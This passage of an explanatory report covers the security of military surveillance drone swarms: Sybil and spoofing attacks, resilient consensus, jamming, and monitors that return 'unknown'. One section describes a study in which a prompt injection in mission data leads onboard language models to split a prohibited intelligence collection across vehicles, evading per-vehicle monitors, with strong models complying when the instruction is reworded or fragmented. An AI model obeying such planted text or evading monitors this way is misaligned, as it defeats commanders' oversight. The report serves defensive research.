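Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, simulated this attack on teams of drones mapping buildings, tunnels, forests and caves. In the main tests, one compromised drone in a team of eight invented teammates that claimed areas to explore and sent false scans. With eight crude fakes, the team left 25 per cent of the space unexplored on average, and 45 per cent in offices. No drone crashed, but the uncompromised drones stopped early because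 their maps looked complete.

The most useful defences relied on the fact that an invented drone has no body. Each drone ignored data from any identity until it had seen a drone at the claimed position or two trusted teammates had reported seeing one. This restored exploration to the level of an unattacked team. A cleverer attacker placed its fakes 30 centimetres from real drones, so that observers saw a body in roughly the right place. The researchers countered this by allowing only one identity per body.

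Two compromised drones working together still got false data through. Each honest drone's map contained 1,386 false cells, compared with about 58 without an attack, probably because the two drones confirmed each other's false data. However, the defences rarely made drones reject honest teammates, which happened only twice in 2,350 missions.

The eight surveillance aircraft could not easily use this defence, because the simulated drones had cameras with a range of six metres and the aircraft may be more than a kilometre apart. The aircraft would need radio ranging or planned meetings to confirm that a teammate exists. Admitting only members with valid certificates would keep out invented identities, but Mahesh and colleagues point out that signed messages do not stop a compromised drone from sending false information under its own identity, a case they did not test.

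### When honest aircraft are wrong

W-MSR protects the team from a minority of hostile members, but a spoofer can make uncompromised aircraft send wrong reports without capturing any of them. Suppose all eight aircraft observe the same lorry, and false satellite signals make six of them calculate their own positions as 300 metres too far east. Those six report the lorry 300 metres east of its true location, while the other two report it correctly.

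With F = 2, each of the six spoofed aircraft discards the two correct reports as extreme. Each correct aircraft discards two of the six false reports, averages the other four with the two correct ones, and moves its estimate 200 metres east. After a few more rounds, all eight agree on a location 300 metres from the lorry.

The mathematical guarantee still holds, because the result lies within the range of the honest aircraft's starting values. But those values can be badly wrong, so the guarantee no longer offers protection. The designers therefore have to either include in F all the aircraft that one spoofer can deceive at once, or give those aircraft an independent way to check their positions. If one transmitter can reach all eight aircraft, no permitted value of F is large enough.

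### When links drop

Lost links can prevent honest aircraft from agreeing, but they do not push them outside their original range. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that if each member loses up to k incoming links, the first robustness number falls by at most k. For the eight aircraft, this gives the following limits, whichever links fail.

| Incoming links lost by each aircraft, at most | Malicious members tolerated | Byzantine members tolerated |
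|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 of 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 7 | 0 | 0 |

A jammer can therefore help a hostile member without sending any false data. If it blocks three incoming links to each aircraft, the guarantee may not cover even one hostile member.

Brief interruptions are less serious, because the honest aircraft will still reach agreement if the network is robust enough at regular intervals. In one of LeBlanc and colleagues' simulations, the network was certain to be robust enough in only one step out of ten, and agreement took longer but did not fail.

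The quadcopter flights suggest that even that may be hard with cheap radios. If 40 per cent of messages fail independently, there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that every aircraft misses at most two of its seven reports in a given round. At two rounds a second, such a round would occur about once every nine minutes. The team might agree sooner, because the table is based on the worst pattern of losses, but the designers could not use the table to prove that it would.

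Timing is another problem. The proof assumes that members exchange values in step, and it guarantees eventual agreement but sets no deadline. Messages between the quadcopters typically took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, but in the later flights the slowest took almost 2.8 seconds, long enough for a surveillance aircraft to fly about 70 metres.

### When someone steals the operator's identity

W-MSR filters the values that members send one another, but an order from the operator normally bypasses the filter. If an opponent steals the operator's credentials, all eight aircraft can be uncompromised, well connected and correctly positioned, and still follow the opponent's orders. If the aircraft instead treated the order as one more value to average, they would discard a genuine order that differed sharply from their current plan.

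A single command sent all the quadcopters to one point. Phillips and colleagues intended it to represent an error in the swarm's controller, but an attacker could send the same command. The collision check stopped the aircraft only because they were about to hit one another, so it would not catch a command to fly to the wrong place.

The designers could require a second person, with separate credentials, to confirm orders that move the whole team or change its boundary. This would slow the operator down, and during jamming the second confirmation might never arrive. The designers could exempt routine orders, but then an opponent with one stolen identity might move the team a little at a time. To prevent this, the aircraft would have to track the total effect of recent orders and require confirmation when it exceeds a limit.

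### What a certifier could demand

The AERoS stages provide a place for each of these problems. For the eight aircraft, a certifier could ask for the following.

| Stage | What the applicant would provide |
|---|---|
| Scope | The number of aircraft an opponent may capture or spoof together, the keys it may hold, and whether it can send different messages to different members |
| Requirements | Absolute limits with a hostile member in the team, and a deadline for reaching agreement |
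| Data | Records of lost and delayed messages from flights under jamming |
| Design | The chosen F, the values that W-MSR protects, and a separate safeguard for claims that it cannot check |
| Verification | A robustness check for every second of the recorded flights, and simulations with liars, invented identities and shared spoofing |
| Deployment | Flights in which testers control one aircraft, and others in which they hold a stolen operator identity |

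Testers should spend little time trying hundreds of false heights, because the proof already covers them. They would learn more by attacking the proof's assumptions, for example by jamming selected links, making one aircraft use several identities, or shifting the positions of six aircraft together. They should also record how often the team rejects an honest member, because an opponent could try to provoke such rejections.

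The hostile aircraft in these trials should run software that the testers can change between flights. A fixed script would show only whether the team can handle one known pattern of false reports. If skilled testers could change the software, they could look for false reports that stay within the range expected from a normal aircraft but still cause the team to leave a valley unwatched. The safety pilots would need a separate radio link to recover the aircraft if the test went wrong.

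The recorded flights might show that the network cannot support even F = 1 under jamming. The applicant could then fit better radios, or fly the aircraft closer together and accept that they can watch a smaller area. The aircraft could also stop using one another's reports when too many links fail, and continue in preassigned areas and height bands. They could no longer cover for a lost aircraft, but a hostile member would have much less influence over them.

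## Monitoring a swarm's mission when communications are contested

Eight surveillance aircraft that keep to preassigned areas under jamming may be carrying out their mission, but their operator can't confirm it from the few reports that get through. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that checks rules for the whole mission and returns "unknown" when it lacks enough evidence to decide. In the paper's simulations, the monitor never reported that the mission followed the rules when jamming or message loss hid a violation. That result depends on every aircraft reporting honestly, and it doesn't show what the aircraft should do when they lose their link.

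### Rules that no single vehicle can check

Unlike a flight-safety monitor, this one checks obligations that depend on what all the vehicles do together. In their main simulation, three drones and a ground vehicle survey two sectors. A large language model (LLM) on each vehicle turns the commander's order into structured tasks, and conventional software does the flying and driving. The monitor looks for three violations:

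- The team collects all four parts of a prohibited intelligence profile of a facility without approval.
- The vehicles' combined radio transmissions exceed a budget meant to keep the team hard to detect.
- A vehicle enters a sensitive zone without prior authorisation.

An attacker plants a note in the mission data with an instruction to divide the collection of information about a facility among the available units. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that a language model reads. One vehicle records the facility's coordinates, and the others collect images, communications details and access routes. Each task is allowed on its own, so every vehicle's monitor reports compliance.

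The transmission budget works in a similar way. In one test, four vehicles each send 300 bytes, which is within the individual limit of 500, but their total of 1,200 exceeds the team's budget of 900. If the attacker sends the same total through only two vehicles, each has to send 600 bytes, which exceeds the individual limit.

The researchers also tried the attack on seven language models. Weaker open models followed the planted instruction. The strongest hosted models refused it when it was overt but complied when the attacker reworded it or delivered it in harmless-looking fragments.

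### How the evidence travels

Each vehicle sends its reports to its group's coordinator. The coordinator gives each report a number and a trusted time, saves it to disk, and keeps sending it to the next server until that server confirms receipt. The mission monitor discards duplicates and treats a gap in the numbers as a missing report. A separate clock beside the monitor ticks once a second, even when no messages arrive.

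The clock matters because a monitor that runs only when it receives a message cannot detect that messages have stopped. Kekatos, Chintri and colleagues (2026), in *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure*, tested the same messaging layer on seven security incidents in simulated networks of connected devices. A monitor that read a shared log file missed six and reported each as an all-clear. The messaging layer preserved all seven. Without the clock, it missed the two that consisted of silence, and nothing in its output showed that anything was wrong.

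The monitor flags any silence that exceeds a set limit, and a longer limit reduces false flags but delays the detection of jamming. Across 300 simulated missions with irregular delays, a two-second limit produced about 2.9 false flags per mission, and a five-second limit about 0.5. A ten-second limit produced none, but the monitor took about nine seconds to detect jamming.

### Why the monitor needs a third answer

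The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) explain that monitors checking a running system often see only part of what happens, so their verdicts may be inconclusive. An opponent who can block messages makes inconclusive verdicts unavoidable. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, a November follow-up by Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), proves that if evidence comes from several vehicles and messages can take any length of time to arrive, no monitor can always be correct, always give a yes or no, and always meet a deadline.

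The proof compares two situations in which the monitor has received reports of three of the four prohibited collection tasks when its deadline arrives. In one, the fourth vehicle collected nothing. In the other, it collected the last part, but a jammer blocked its report. The monitor has the same messages in both, so it must give the same verdict. "Unknown" is the only verdict that is correct in both, because "no violation" would be wrong if the report was blocked and "violation" would be wrong if the vehicle collected nothing.

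The July design therefore attaches a completeness rating to every verdict. If the monitor finds a violation in the reports it has, that verdict stands even if other reports are missing. If it finds no violation but the evidence is incomplete, it changes the verdict from "no violation" to "unknown".

The table shows how this worked when the simulation contained all three violations.

| Monitor | No interference | One report lost | One vehicle jammed | Violations wrongly cleared |
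|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate monitor on each vehicle | 0 of 3 detected | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Central monitor on an ordinary network | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Central monitor that tracks missing evidence | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, and 1 unknown | 1 of 3, and 2 unknown | 0 |

The new monitor improved on the ordinary central one by marking as unknown three violations that the ordinary monitor cleared. It detected no more violations than the ordinary monitor. Across four kinds of prohibited objective, the ordinary monitor wrongly cleared 9 of 18 violations, while the new one cleared none. In 500 randomised missions that each lost one essential report, the ordinary monitor cleared the violation every time and the new one never did.

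The new monitor's perfect score of three out of three was guaranteed in the conditions without interference, because one of its own runs without interference defined the correct answers. The ordinary monitor had no way to return "unknown", so the comparison supports tracking missing evidence in general more than it supports this particular network. Kekatos and colleagues describe the tests as controlled experiments, not a measure of accuracy in operations. The tests used real messaging software and simulated flight dynamics, but no physical vehicles. The monitor cannot detect a harmful objective that nobody wrote into its rules, or one that an attacker spreads over several missions.

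### Destroyed coordinators and departed aircraft

The November work exposed a weakness in the earlier messaging design. The coordinator numbers the reports, so an opponent who destroys the coordinator also destroys the evidence that its unsent reports existed. When Kekatos and colleagues simulated this, the monitor wrongly cleared a violation in all six runs, for up to 22 consecutive checks.

Having each vehicle number its own reports cut that to seven checks. To remove the error, the monitor had to limit its verdict to the latest time for which every vehicle had accounted for its reports, which put its verdicts about four checks behind the present on average. Vehicles also had to keep their reports until the mission monitor itself confirmed receipt, because lost reports could not otherwise be replaced.

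Numbering reports does not reveal the loss of a vehicle's final report, because no later number arrives to show the gap. Each vehicle therefore regularly sends a short summary with its highest report number so far. In simulation, the summary took 24 of the 364 bytes that each vehicle sent per period, and leaving it out caused wrong all-clears in 25 of 72 checks.

The monitor also needs a record of planned departures, because it can't otherwise distinguish an aircraft that has left the team from one that an opponent is jamming. In a test with four sectors, treating silence as departure caused 24 wrong all-clears. Treating every silent aircraft as still present left 27 checks unresolved even though the aircraft had gone. With departure records, the monitor made neither error.

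### An example: every sector every ten minutes

Suppose each of the eight surveillance aircraft watches its own sector, and the team must view every sector at least once every ten minutes. At 10:30 the monitor checks whether each sector has been viewed since 10:20. Aircraft 7 and 8 have fallen silent, and a report from aircraft 6 is late.

| Sector | Latest view the monitor knows of | Other evidence | Verdict at 10:30 |
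|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | After 10:22 in each | No reports missing | True |
| 6 | 10:19 | Aircraft 6 is still transmitting, and its summary shows one missing report | Unknown |
| 7 | 10:17 | Aircraft 7 has been silent since 10:18 | Unknown |
| 8 | 10:23 | Aircraft 8 has been silent since 10:24 | True until 10:33 |

The verdict for the whole team is true if all eight sector verdicts are true, false if any is false, and unknown otherwise. At 10:30 it is unknown. The missing report arrives at 10:32 and shows that aircraft 6 viewed its sector at 10:26, so the verdict for sector 6 becomes true. The team's verdict stays unknown because sector 7 is still unknown. At 10:33, sector 8 becomes unknown as well.

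A monitor can confirm that someone viewed sector 8 even when that sector's aircraft is silent, because one genuine report is enough to prove it. Proving that nobody viewed the sector requires complete evidence. For prohibited actions, one genuine report can prove a violation, but proving compliance requires complete evidence.

If aircraft 7 had instead sent a departure record at 10:18, and no other aircraft could view its sector, the verdict for sector 7 would be false from 10:27. If the aircraft could cover for one another, the verdict would still be unknown, since aircraft 8 might have viewed sector 7 after falling silent.

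At 10:30 the operator should tell the commander that the last confirmed view of sector 7 was at 10:17, and send a neighbouring aircraft to look. The sectors are 1.5 kilometres apart, so the neighbour needs a minute each way and can check sector 7 without breaking the ten-minute rule in its own sector. It should fly at a different height, because aircraft 7 may still be there. The operator should also prepare to cover sector 8 before 10:33.

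Giacomossi and colleagues automate part of this response. When a drone's regular messages stop, their swarm removes it from the active list and gives its search area to other drones. That is a sensible precaution, but the monitor should not record the silent drone as departed.

If the neighbour views sector 7 at 10:34, the verdict becomes true from then on. The verdict for 10:27 to 10:34 remains unknown until aircraft 7 reconnects and sends its stored reports.

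### Who may speak on the network

The monitor can use these reports only if it can identify who sent them. This is harder in a coalition, where aircraft from several countries may first meet in combat. *Instant Friend-or-Foe Identification for Stealth Devices in Coalition-Drone Swarms* (Lassfolk and Kari, 2025) proposes giving each drone a certificate before deployment. An authority trusted by the drone's country signs the certificate, and the drone also stores the public keys of the authorities its partners trust.

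Every message then carries the sender's certificate, a time, a sequence number and a digital signature. The receiver makes four checks:

1. It looks for the certificate's issuer on its list of trusted authorities.
2. It compares the message's time with its own clock, to reject old messages that an opponent has recorded and replayed.
3. It verifies that the certificate is genuine and still valid.
4. It verifies the signature, which would not match if anyone had altered the message.

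The receiver can do all this without transmitting. A valuable drone can monitor a cheap drone's transmissions to a third, confirm that the cheap drone is an ally, and only then send it a message to relay. Conventional methods require the two drones to exchange messages first, which could reveal the valuable drone's position.

Lassfolk and Kari cite earlier work that puts the extra traffic at 13 to 27 per cent for messages carrying 500 to 1,000 bytes of data. The proportion would be much higher for the monitor's 24-byte summaries, because a common type of signature alone takes 64 bytes. Lassfolk and Kari present the method as program outlines and do not test it on drones.

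The time check can block late evidence that the monitor needs. If aircraft 6 retransmitted its original message six minutes later, the receiver might reject it as a replay. The aircraft should instead put the old observation, with its original time, inside a new signed message. Clocks also need protection, since an aircraft that sets its clock by false satellite signals could start rejecting its allies' messages.

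A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the message is true. An opponent who captures aircraft 7 with its keys can send a signed report that the aircraft had viewed sector 7 at 10:29. The report would pass all four checks, and the monitor would change a correct "unknown" to a false "true".

Kekatos and colleagues exclude vehicles that send false reports from their main design, but they tested one way to detect them. Vehicles that had transmitted 1,200 bytes reported only 800, which was under the budget of 900. A separate radio sensor measured the true total and revealed the false report. When the researchers jammed that sensor, the monitor's verdict became "unknown". In the equivalent check for the eight aircraft, a second aircraft would occasionally view each sector and the monitor would compare the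 images.

Lassfolk and Kari suggest limiting the damage from captured drones with short-lived certificates or a blacklist. They leave open who may blacklist a drone and how to distribute the list during a mission. If captures are equally likely at any time, a 24-hour certificate gives an opponent 12 hours of use on average, and a two-hour certificate gives one hour. But a team that cannot renew its two-hour certificates during a long period of jamming would stop trusting its own members.

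### What to do when the link fails

The monitor can show that contact has failed, but designers have to decide in advance what each aircraft will do next.

| Choice | Safety cost | Legal cost | How an opponent could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the task | Nobody can move the aircraft out of the way of other traffic | An armed aircraft could attack after civilians arrive, and nobody could cancel the attack | Cut the link, then deceive the aircraft while no operator is watching |
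| Hold by circling | Batteries run down, and eight aircraft need separate heights | A false position could take the circle into another country's airspace | Shoot at an aircraft on a predictable path |
| Return to base | Eight aircraft may converge on one landing site | The commander loses information that could help protect civilians | Clear the valley by jamming, or follow an aircraft to its operator |
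| Abort by landing at once | The aircraft may land on people or roads | The state may have to answer for injuries and damage | Choose where to jam, then collect the aircraft and its keys |

In a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, US Army officer Matthew Corbett argues that drones should continue their mission after losing contact. He proposes giving them a version of the commander's intent, the statement of purpose that soldiers follow when they are cut off from headquarters. In his example, jammed reconnaissance drones visit a list of areas in order and look for specified equipment. If a drone finds any, it flies back towards the point where it lost its link, and then on towards its operator, until it can report. This would preserve much of the mission's value, but an opponent who knew the rule could wait near that point or follow the drone to its operator.

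Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, is more concerned with what happens when the link returns. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, he argues that an autonomous weapon should lose permissions immediately when the evidence supporting them fails, and regain them slowly. If one good signal restored full permission, an opponent could use short bursts of jamming to control when the weapon may fire. One objection is that jamming would then protect the enemy. He answers that the weapon could still navigate, observe and relay data when it may not attack.

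Slow recovery suits permission to fire, but it could badly weaken a surveillance team if designers also applied it to movement. Suppose the eight aircraft turn for home after ten seconds without a link and turn back only after the link has been good for 60 seconds. If an opponent jams them for 20 seconds, they fly away for 70 seconds and need another 70 to return, which leaves a 140-second gap in surveillance. If they turned back as soon as the link returned, the gap would be only 20 seconds. An opponent who repeated the burst each time they arrived could keep them away more than 90 per cent of the time while jamming for only about 13 per cent of it.

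A better rule would have these unarmed aircraft keep watching their own sectors at separate heights for a limited time, such as 20 minutes. They could then leave one at a time, with the order and route chosen at random from a set the authority has approved. When the link returned, they would resume normal work at once, but the operator would treat their stored vehicle reports as doubtful until someone had checked them. British rules would class this as an autonomous operation.

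Approving several lost-link rules in advance also has a legal advantage. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* explains that US soldiers invalidate a fielded weapon's legal review if they substantially change the weapon's intended use or effects. If an opponent learned to exploit one rule on an armed team, commanders could switch to another approved rule without waiting for new legal advice.

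### Evidence for the chosen rule

An approving authority should see the rule tested by people trying to exploit it. Oktenli notes that a US manual on testing autonomous systems already calls for electronic attack and the study of degraded states, but does not make changes in a weapon's permissions a standard measurement. For the eight aircraft, the authority could ask for the following.

| Question | Evidence |
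|---|---|
| Do the aircraft follow the rule? | Flights in which testers cut the operator's link, the links between aircraft, and both, with steady and pulsed jamming |
| Are other people safe? | Measured distances when all eight aircraft react together, and an airspace and battery plan for the longest flight without a link |
| How much does an opponent gain? | Minutes of lost surveillance for each minute of jamming, with testers free to choose the timing |
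| Are the monitor's verdicts correct? | 300 trials with an unwatched sector and missing reports, in which the monitor never returns "true" |
| What can a captured aircraft do? | Trials in which testers hold valid keys and send false views |
| Does the operator respond well? | Exercises that measure how soon operators notice an unknown sector and send another aircraft |
| For an armed team, when may it fire? | A record of its permissions throughout each attack, including after the link returns |

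Three hundred trials without a failure would again put the failure rate below one in 100 with 95 per cent confidence, and most of the trials could run in simulation. For an armed team, the U.S. Department of Defense also requires the operator's display to give "transparent feedback on system status", and showing an explicit "unknown" would help to meet that requirement.

The authority would also need to limit unknown verdicts, because a monitor that always returned "unknown" would pass all 300 trials. In the November simulations, the monitor returned "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks even when vehicles sent every report and summary, although two of the three runs included deliberate interference. The applicant should report the rate of unknown verdicts separately for clear links and for each kind of jamming, so that a commander knows how often to expect a definite verdict.
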